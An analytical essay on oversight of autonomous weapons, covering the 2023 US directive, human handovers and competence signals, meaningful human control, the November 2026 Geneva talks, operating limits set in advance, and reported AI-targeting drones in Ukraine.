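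A smaller change may matter as much for handovers. The weapon must now "obtain" operator input, whereas before it had to "seek" it. Read literally, the 2012 text allowed a weapon to send a request, receive no answer and carry on, which the new wording seems to rule out. But testing and training, which in 2012 had to "ensure" that weapons would behave like this, have since 2023 only had to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

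The clause still falls well short of the view in this section, because it applies only when a weapon cannot stay within its constraints, and a weapon can stay within them while being wrong about its target. A drone needs only a clock and a satellite-navigation receiver to detect that its time has run out or that it has left its area, but neither would help if it mistook a bus for a missile launcher inside that area before time ran out. The words "environmental constraints" come closer, because a drone that a commander allows to attack only in clear weather needs some way of recognising snow. But the commander has to think of snow first, whereas a good competence signal would also react to conditions nobody had listed. A weapon that aborts without handing over also satisfies the clause, so people who prefer fixed limits to handovers can cite it too.

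Other parts of the 2023 directive deal with reliability more directly. Before the Pentagon fields most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that a "monitoring regime" exists to identify changes in the environment, the data inputs or the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. The directive doesn't require the monitoring to alert an operator during an engagement, so the regime could be a competence signal on the weapon or an office that reviews mission data every month. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", but the directive doesn't define status to include the chance that the current label is wrong.

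The directive also leaves open how to weigh unintended engagements against mission objectives. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging. This is the same trade-off as in the worked example, but the directive gives no numbers for it. The Pentagon's research and engineering chief is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe a weapon must be before officials approve it.

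The senior review also has gaps. Guns and missiles that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision are exempt if they attack only equipment, although the general clause still covers them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a provision on notification of these waivers, with added requirements about legal reviews.

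The directive covers only weapon systems, which appears to exclude targeting software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and concludes that this would require a new definition. Under the present definition, a tool that recommends hundreds of targets a day does not have to stop or signal for human help when conditions change.

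The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, came closer to a true handover rule. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) presents the practices that grew out of the Commission's work on ethics, and a version of it is an appendix to the Commission's final report, which all 15 commissioners approved. It recommends that agencies write policies on when and how a machine should pass a task to a human and when the human should pass it back, and that they keep checking whether this division of work is succeeding. It also warns that people may freeze when a handover surprises them, and that the machine may misread what the human intends and do something unexpected.

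The same document recommends that systems report their confidence to operators, alert them when the environment differs significantly from the one in training, and flag internal inconsistencies that call for caution. Together, these amount to a competence signal. Horvitz and colleagues want stated probabilities to be well calibrated but acknowledge limits to how far anyone can trust a system's estimate of its own correctness. They also advise designers to weigh the relative strengths of people and machines, in line with the research on learning to defer, and not to assume that a human in the loop is a reliable failsafe.

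This advice is for all national security agencies and covers hiring software as well as weapons, but it does not bind the Pentagon. It also gives no threshold for the alert, so an agency could follow it and still set the threshold so low that the alert almost never sounds.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 wording therefore remains the best guide to American policy.

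The memorandum gives some idea of what the new version may favour. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of "robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, and "controllability" means that people can monitor and correct a system. A weapon that keeps working in snow would meet the aim of robustness, and one that signals that it needs human help in snow might meet the aim of controllability. The memorandum does not mention handovers or require a system to report its own confidence.

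The update has made some members of Congress uneasy. An earlier Pentagon order required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, implied that the department would reassess its previous restraints. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports concern among Democrats that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing, sped up fielding or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

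## The case for a human deciding throughout

Under a handover rule, a person looks only at the cases the machine flags as uncertain. Critics of this rule want a person to decide the other cases too, because the machine can be wrong in those without anyone noticing. They usually call this meaningful human control, a term the British campaign group Article 36 brought into use in 2013. A soldier's approval of a strike does not meet this standard if the soldier lacks the time to examine the strike or the information to question it.

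### What supporters ask for

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use. An ICRC working paper (2026) would also confine them to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. They could not be used against a house or bridge that becomes a target only because of how the enemy uses it.

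The ICRC therefore accepts that nobody approves each shot at an incoming missile, so long as the limits let the user keep control. It is much stricter about weapons that attack people and about unpredictable ones. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon counts as unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee the outcome, whether because of the weapon's design or because of something that happens during use. A drone whose classifier stops working over a desert seems to fit that description. On this view, a force should not use such a drone at all, even if the drone can ask a human for help.

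Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants new international law to guarantee human control over force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding treaty in 2026. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment". In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define it.

Some soldiers also hold this view. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.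 Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but does not want AI to make the decision. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little ambiguity. On a street in a war zone, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge this from behaviour and context. Ramos argues that AI cannot, even with more data, because it "computes; it does not judge".

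That last claim is the weakest part of the essay. General-purpose AI models can now describe a street scene and reason about what a figure in a window may be doing, but there is little public evidence on whether they can do so reliably in smoke, against an enemy who is trying to fool them.

### The cases in which the machine does not ask

Supporters of human control object that a machine that chooses which cases to refer to a human also decides every case it doesn't refer. The drone in the last section's example referred the decision to its operator when it put the probability of a lawful target between 0.30 and 0.94, and struck by itself above 0.94. In the example with 1,000 objects, the analyst saw 200, and the machine dealt with the other 800 without human review and got 32 of them wrong.

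A person chose the figure of 0.94, but they were deciding about a category of cases, perhaps months earlier, and knew nothing about this particular vehicle outside this village.

How much the objection matters in practice depends on how often the machine is overconfident. In the drone example, asking cost 6, and striking on a reported 0.97 cost 3 if the report was right but 20 if the true figure was 0.80. Let s be the share of the 0.97 reports for which the true figure is 0.80. Always asking is better when

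3 × (1 − s) + 20 × s > 6

which works out at s above 3/17, or about 18 percent. A well-tested system in familiar conditions should do much better than that. After a distribution shift it could easily do worse, as the experimental model that General Simpson described did.

The objection also applies mainly to strikes. A drone that holds fire without asking has made a decision too, but one that harms no civilian directly. A force could therefore let the machine refuse to strike and never let it strike without approval. Suppose an analyst judges all 1,000 objects without seeing the machine's answer, and the force strikes only when both call the target lawful. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same object in only about 13 cases:

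800 × 0.04 × 0.12 + 200 × 0.40 × 0.12 = 13.4

The handover left 56 errors. The drawback of having a human decide throughout is that the analyst and the machine will disagree about some 205 objects, and the force will have to hold fire or look again each time. In a real operation, the analyst may also start copying the machine's answers to keep up with so many objects.

### Legal duties and the rules on doubt

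The law of war places its duties on people. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable and that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". Supporters of human control conclude that a person has to make lethal decisions.

The most detailed rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about that person's status. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship, when there is doubt about whether the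 enemy is using them for military action.

Under these articles, some person must take responsibility for an attack, but they don't specify how close to the strike that person must decide. An artillery officer who fires at a grid reference, like a commander who launches a drone, cannot see the target at the moment of impact. The required timing depends largely on what counts as one attack. If a drone's two-hour search of a valley is a single attack, the commander might be able to make the necessary judgements at launch, but if every vehicle it hits is a separate attack, somebody has to verify each one.

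"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Several states gave this definition when they ratified the Protocol, and some later weapons treaties use it too. A second look is feasible if a drone has the fuel for another pass and nothing is about to happen, but it may not be for a ship's crew with a missile ten seconds away.

Almost every attack involves slight doubt, so the presumption's effect depends heavily on how strong the doubt must be to trigger it. When Britain ratified the treaty, it stated that Article 50 applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the article does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. In the 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonable person with the attacker's information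 would have believed the target was a combatant.

A machine's low confidence does not by itself amount to doubt under the rules, which concern what the people responsible have reason to believe, but it is part of their information. If a tool labels a man as a fighter and its competence signal indicates that it is right about half the time in those conditions, the label is very weak evidence. Unless other evidence shows that he is a fighter, the commander should presume that he is a civilian. If soldiers have just watched him fire a rocket, the low reading hardly matters. High confidence does not remove doubt either if it is snowing and the commander knows that the tool fails in snow.

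When an autonomous weapon encounters an unclear target, there may be no person present to doubt whether it should attack, so the person who activates it has to decide beforehand how it will respond. They can set a threshold or rule out places where unclear targets are likely. If the weapon detects that it is unreliable and can still reach its operator, the operator has a chance to verify the target or call off the attack. The law therefore gives some support to this handover, but it does not permit ignoring the cases in which the weapon reports no problem.

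About 175 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. Customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding, also applies to non-parties. A 2005 ICRC study lists the duty to verify targets as customary. The presumption of civilian status is more controversial. The Pentagon used to deny in its Law of War Manual that this presumption was customary law, but since revising the manual in 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

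Minab shows how the presumption can fail. It protects a school only if somebody doubts that the building is a military target, and the old records described a naval base. The duty to verify is more useful there, because a recent image would have raised that doubt. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed warnings about stale intelligence, those commanders already had a reason to check.

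### Blame without control

Supporters of human control also object to late handovers because a person who receives a decision at the last moment may be blamed for it without having had any real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and in the same way an operator who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

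A civilian accident came close to this kind of handover. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and that it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was partly at fault, but no one could have taken over in the 0.2 seconds after the alert.

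The second Patriot shooting of 2003 raises the same problem. After the loss of the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on Hawley's account, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status in preparation, and that order triggered an automatic engagement. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Investigators looking for the last human action before the launch would find that order.

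This is a strong objection to handovers that come too late, but not to all handovers. An operator who gets three minutes, the raw pictures and the authority to refuse has real control. An army can also assign responsibility to the officer who set the alert threshold. The objection applies equally to a human who nominally decides throughout, such as an analyst who approves hundreds of recommendations a day at a glance and will take the blame for the bad ones.

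### Is five seconds enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in April 2026 that Congress require giving a human at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. The group wants human approval to be the norm, so that a force has to justify removing the person.

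The group calls five seconds a conservative minimum, but by its own evidence that is too short for real control. It says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. One of its sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who had to take in traffic, not decide whether a stranger was a combatant. In the same paper, the group argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot really process a recommendation and override it. It puts the Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado in that category, although the British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute.

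Judging by figures from the Iran war, the minimum would require little time. The proposal concerns autonomous weapons, not tools like Maven, but if one officer spent five seconds on each of the about 340 targets that American forces struck per day, the work would take 28 minutes.

The exemption might also have kept the rule from covering either of the shootings that the group uses as evidence, because Patriot is a defensive system with very little time to react. The waiver could become routine in a long war. Congress would also have to specify what happens if the five seconds pass without an answer. Meaningful human control would require the weapon to hold fire, because firing by default would give the operator only a chance to veto.

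Even so, the rule would stop a weapon from attacking the instant it detects something, and Congress would learn from the notifications how often commanders remove the human. Scharre has pointed out that the delay need not be long, because homing missiles already steer themselves and the person only has to authorise the target. Jamming is a harder problem, because an enemy who cuts the link disarms any weapon that must wait for a human. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that this is the strongest military case for autonomy, but adds that without a link nobody can call the weapon back when it makes a mistake.

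### Whether accuracy would make it acceptable

All the objections so far would weaken if machines became reliable enough, but some supporters of human control hold that killing a person on a machine's judgement would still be wrong. Hinds told NPR that the ethical problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" in a joint statement reported by The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. They think a person's death should follow from another person's judgement about them, not from a match between sensor data and a profile.

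The main reply is that this compares machines with an ideal soldier. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. By one estimate, people misidentifying targets caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. Ramos, who led elite troops and had air support and radio contact, made the same kind of mistake. Deptula goes further in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that well-designed autonomous weapons used by experienced operators could make the use of force more ethical.

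Human error shows that a human decision is not necessarily safe, but it does not show that a machine would have done better in the same place. On Ramos's mountain every source supported the same conclusion, and software working from the same intercepts and sightings might have reached it with as much confidence. To do better, it would have needed something the platoon lacked, such as a reliable position for every friendly soldier.

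In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller that the moral problem comes from a machine taking over a role that people had always understood to rest on human judgement, whether or not the machine decides as humans do. In *Crimes of Dispassion* they also warn against making violence more systematic, and point to colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. But humans gave the orders and did most of the killing in those cases, so the examples support requiring people who are able and willing to refuse, which is a stricter condition than having a human in the loop.

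Suppose that in 100 comparable strikes a machine would wrongly kill two civilians and soldiers would wrongly kill six. Someone who rejects machine killing however accurate it is must accept four more deaths. They could answer that nobody has such figures for a real battlefield, or that an accurate and cheap weapon would lead to many more strikes. Both answers are reasonable, but they concern consequences, and better evidence could overturn them. The conviction that a human being is owed a human decision does not depend on such evidence. People who share it will find the handover inadequate even with a perfect competence signal, because the drone would still kill without a human decision whenever the signal showed it was competent. The argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, since its targets are not people.

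### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Supporters hoped to turn these demands into a treaty at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

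Early on Saturday 21 November, after a week of talks, the conference gave its expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about 2:00 that morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

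Russia maintained that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier working paper, it had argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms and proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

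ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Three days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should take hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to seek one outside the convention. States did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could prohibit drones from choosing their own human targets, but it would not bind countries that stay out.

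## The case for setting limits in advance instead of handing over

A handover and continuous human control both need a person who can see the weapon's sensor data and respond in time. Supporters of fixed operating bounds think that in a war against a well-equipped enemy, often no one will be able to do this. They want commanders to make the difficult judgments before activation, when they choose the bounds.

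### When nobody can answer

A drone's request for help travels by radio, and armies tend to jam radio most heavily around what they most want to protect, such as headquarters and air-defence radars. They also put their best camouflage and decoys there. Jamming is therefore most likely to block the request in the places where the drone is most likely to need help.

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones under a rule that a drone must ask a human when it cannot identify a target with confidence, and abort if the request fails. Forty of the drones find such a target. If the communications link works nine times in ten, four requests fail and four drones abort. If jamming cuts that to one in ten, 36 drones abort, and the enemy has stopped them without shooting any down.

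The Pentagon's policy directive already requires a weapon to stop or obtain human input if it cannot stay within its constraints. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) takes this to mean that a weapon must self-destruct or return to base if it cannot get new guidance, and sees this as an extra burden on units that fight where communications are poor.

Some engagements happen too fast to request a human decision, even when the communications link works. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small anti-tank munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which picks its own target within seconds. Approving every attack would require 40 operators, each watching one munition. Work also warns that a blanket rule requiring human supervision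 could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which can be very inaccurate. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

A pause can also get a force's own soldiers killed. Deveraux argues that a planned strike near civilians requires high certainty, but that a unit about to lose its position can accept less. In one of the monograph's scenarios, a swarm of small drones protects ground troops by flying into enemy aircraft. A soldier supervises the swarm on a tablet but may stop supervising it when the unit comes under attack, because the unit needs that soldier in the fight. An alert from the swarm would then go unseen or reach a soldier who was busy shooting.

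This argument is stronger for a swarm that attacks other drones than for weapons that attack people or vehicles. When enemy troops overrun a position, the two sides are very close, and a weapon allowed to fire with less certainty is more likely to hit its own side.

### Judgement before launch

According to Work, a force has exercised appropriate human judgement if the weapon's attack follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. The weapon then needs no further approval as long as it stays within its authorised bounds.

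The best historical example is the CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. It lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Its software ignored surface ships, there were no civilian vessels at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. Work judges that the risk of a wrong attack was extremely low. The mine didn't need a competence signal, because there was almost nothing nearby that it could mistake for a target.

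Another of Work's examples shows how much harder this is on land. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly as far as 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders worried that limits set in advance would not keep it from attacking the wrong things, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link to an operator could have solved this, but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack.

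Deveraux proposes four kinds of rules to make such weapons acceptable. "Certification" requires the people who plan and launch the missions to have trained on these weapons. "Authority" requires orders to state who may launch them. A division or a joint task force might control weapons that go deep into enemy territory, while a battalion could launch less controversial ones. "Restrictions" are the operating limits, and staff would work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. "Accountability" covers investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps, like the one for military aviation.

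The checklist is sensible, but one of the monograph's own scenarios shows how easily a limit can be too loose. In it, loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, watch an enemy supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles, or a bulk fuel carrier. Three farm lorries would qualify, and so would an aid convoy. Deveraux also accepts that many strikes deep in enemy territory would go unobserved. The follow-up surveillance recommended in the monograph might find some of the mistakes, but the rest could not be investigated.

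Deveraux also wants the Pentagon to redefine the "loop" to cover a weapon's design and use as a whole, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. Human decisions before launch matter, but a definition that every weapon meets cannot help a commander decide which ones to trust. By this definition, the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado was under human control throughout.

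The United States takes a similar position in the Geneva talks. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), written by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, describes the March 2026 session. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or judgement over a weapon's whole life cycle. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It repeated its usual argument that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters and that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose enemies ignore it. It also maintains that responsibility stays with the people who set a mission's limits, monitor the weapon and review its legality.

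On this view, the right amount of human input depends on the weapon and the place. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less than a loitering munition over a city. Mako and Al-Thani doubt that such a flexible standard will last through a long war. They point to Gaza, where Israeli operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender generated. But those operators were approving targets one by one, so the example also supports relying on careful planning rather than on a hurried reviewer.

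### The drone that mistakes school buses for tanks

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, discusses a hypothetical drone in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The drone circles over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives onto the first one it finds. In tests it recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles.

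The 99 percent gives no indication of how often the drone will hit a bus, because that depends on what it comes across. If it encounters A armoured vehicles and B buses, and nothing else confuses it, then

share of attacks that hit a bus = 0.10 × B / (0.99 × A + 0.10 × B)

On a battlefield with one bus for every ten armoured vehicles, 1 percent of the drone's attacks hit a bus. With equal numbers of each, the share is about 9 percent. In a town with ten buses for every armoured vehicle, it is about half, although the drone and its test scores are the same.

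Trumbull recommends changing what the drone encounters. The commander could launch it only at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from every known school, since buses usually park there. In a built-up area, the commander could also choose a smaller warhead.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could achieve. Suppose a district has 40 school buses, and enough drones are searching it to inspect each bus they can reach once. By day, 30 of the buses are carrying children. At night, each bus has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying children, and 36 are parked at schools. The table gives the expected number of buses carrying children that the drones would hit at the tested error rate of 10 percent and at 40 percent.

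| Situation | Buses with children within reach | Hit at 10 percent | Hit at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no limits | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Night only | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Night, and no flying near schools | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| The same limits, but half the schools are missing from the map | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| The same limits, but lessons have moved to the evening and 20 full buses are on the road | 20 | 2 | 8 |

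With both limits in place, the expected number of full buses hit drops from 3 to 0.004, without a handover or better software. The limits also help if the software is worse than the tests suggested. That could well be the case, because engineers may have measured the 10 percent error rate by day, and a parked bus with a cold engine looks different to an infrared camera at night. Even with a 40 percent error rate at night, the drones would hit far fewer full buses than with a 10 percent error rate by day. Unlike a competence signal, a good limit helps even if nobody detects that the software has become unreliable.

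The wrong map does little harm here, because the buses it exposes are nearly all empty. The changed timetable undoes about two-thirds of the benefit. If power cuts or shelling have led the schools to teach in the evening, the drones fly under the night limit when the buses are full. Even if the drones stayed within every limit and their software performed as it did in testing, they would still be expected to hit two full buses.

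The size of the area and the length of the search affect the risk more simply. Trumbull mentions a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. If the commander cut this to 10 square miles and two hours, the weapon would meet about 120 times fewer buses and about 120 times fewer tanks, assuming both were spread evenly. To improve the ratio of tanks to buses, the commander has to exclude places and hours in which buses are common and tanks are rare, and needs good intelligence to identify them.

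A smaller warhead protects people near the target. If the commander halves the blast radius and bystanders are spread evenly, about a quarter as many are within it. But if the drone mistakes a bus for a tank, the smaller warhead still hits the bus directly.

An enemy that discovers a limit can also exploit it. A 500-foot radius around a school covers about 18 acres, which is enough room to park tanks. Tanks parked there would put the school in danger from other weapons, and the commander would have to either drop the limit or give up the targets.

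Trumbull argues that the law requires a commander to make a reasonable judgement in good faith, based on the information they have or should have, but not to be certain. Other long-range weapons also involve uncertainty, because conditions at the target can change while the weapon is in flight. The ICRC wants similar limits, so it agrees with Trumbull on much of the method, but not on weapons that target people.

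### Carry on, abort or ask

A weapon that is unsure of its own performance can carry on with its best guess, abort the attack, or hand the decision to a human. Supporters of limits set in advance mostly want it to abort, and to carry on only when aborting would be more dangerous.

Aborting suits a loitering munition because usually nobody's life depends on an attack in the next few seconds. If the drone breaks off its dive, the force may miss a chance to destroy a launcher, and perhaps lose the drone as well, but it can often send another drone later. Aborting can still do harm, since the launcher may fire in the meantime and a drone that self-destructs may cause damage where it explodes.

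A missile flying towards a ship at 300 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the reach of a close-in gun, in five seconds. If the gun aborts, the missile hits the ship, and if it hands the decision to the crew, the missile will probably hit before anyone answers. The gun therefore has to keep engaging the missile, and the crew has to decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic.

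How sure the system should be depends on what else the object could be. Suppose a missile hit would kill 50 sailors and every life counts equally. If p is the probability that the object is a missile and N is the number of people who would die if it is an aircraft, firing has the lower expected loss of life when

50 × p > N × (1 − p)

For a military jet with a crew of two, this holds for any p above about 4 percent. For an airliner with 290 people on board, it holds only above 85 percent. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner carrying that many people, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed everyone on board. Work attributes the shootdown to overloaded human commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented it. A crew can also reduce the danger by setting a limit, such as allowing automatic fire only at objects that fly faster than any airliner.

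A weapon with limits set in advance must still monitor its own performance. A drone meant to abort when snow makes its classifier unreliable needs a competence signal, just as it would for a handover. Area limits depend on navigation, and an enemy who jams the radio link can often jam satellite navigation too. The drone may then fail to detect that it has left its area, unless it can find its position another way, such as by comparing the ground below with stored images.

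### Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have reportedly tested weapons of this kind. So far they have used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator has picked the target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

The earliest reported case with deaths is a Ukrainian test in 2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut, then switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they found in a set area. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who disclosed the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

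The evidence for this case is thin. It comes mainly from a manufacturer with an interest in making its drones sound effective, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds the caveat "if true". InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and Kokhanovskyy's side concluded from this that the autonomous drones had killed them. On an active front, something else could have killed the soldiers. The same article cites a Ukrainian commander who said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. If the account is right, the force limited the area but not the type of target, so the drones could equally have attacked Ukrainian soldiers or civilians who had strayed into the area.

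There is more physical evidence for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous AI targeting. Ukrainian investigators say the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. They found small Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted and held images of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course, and code for the kinds of target it was meant to recognise. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software was meant to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank.

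Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes that buyers can get it from resellers (*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The findings all come from the Ukrainian side. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones, but according to Meduza, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. In an agency report carried by Digi.no (*Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*), Kateryna Bondar, an AI researcher at CSIS, called the chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. That is a more cautious claim than saying a machine chose these victims, though it seems likely that the drone flew without a pilot.

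The same agency report says that the drone hit a wall before it reached the petrol station. If so, the three people probably died because of a navigation error, not because the software mistook them for a target. The drone had no antenna, so it could not have handed the decision to a human. People made the important decision when they sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, where it could have killed people even if it had flown perfectly. The drone had a destination and a target type, but those limits did not keep it away from civilians.

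Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. As of August, there were no reports of deaths from those tests.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is also reorganising its forces around drones and robots. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have a first version working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from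 Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component of the command.

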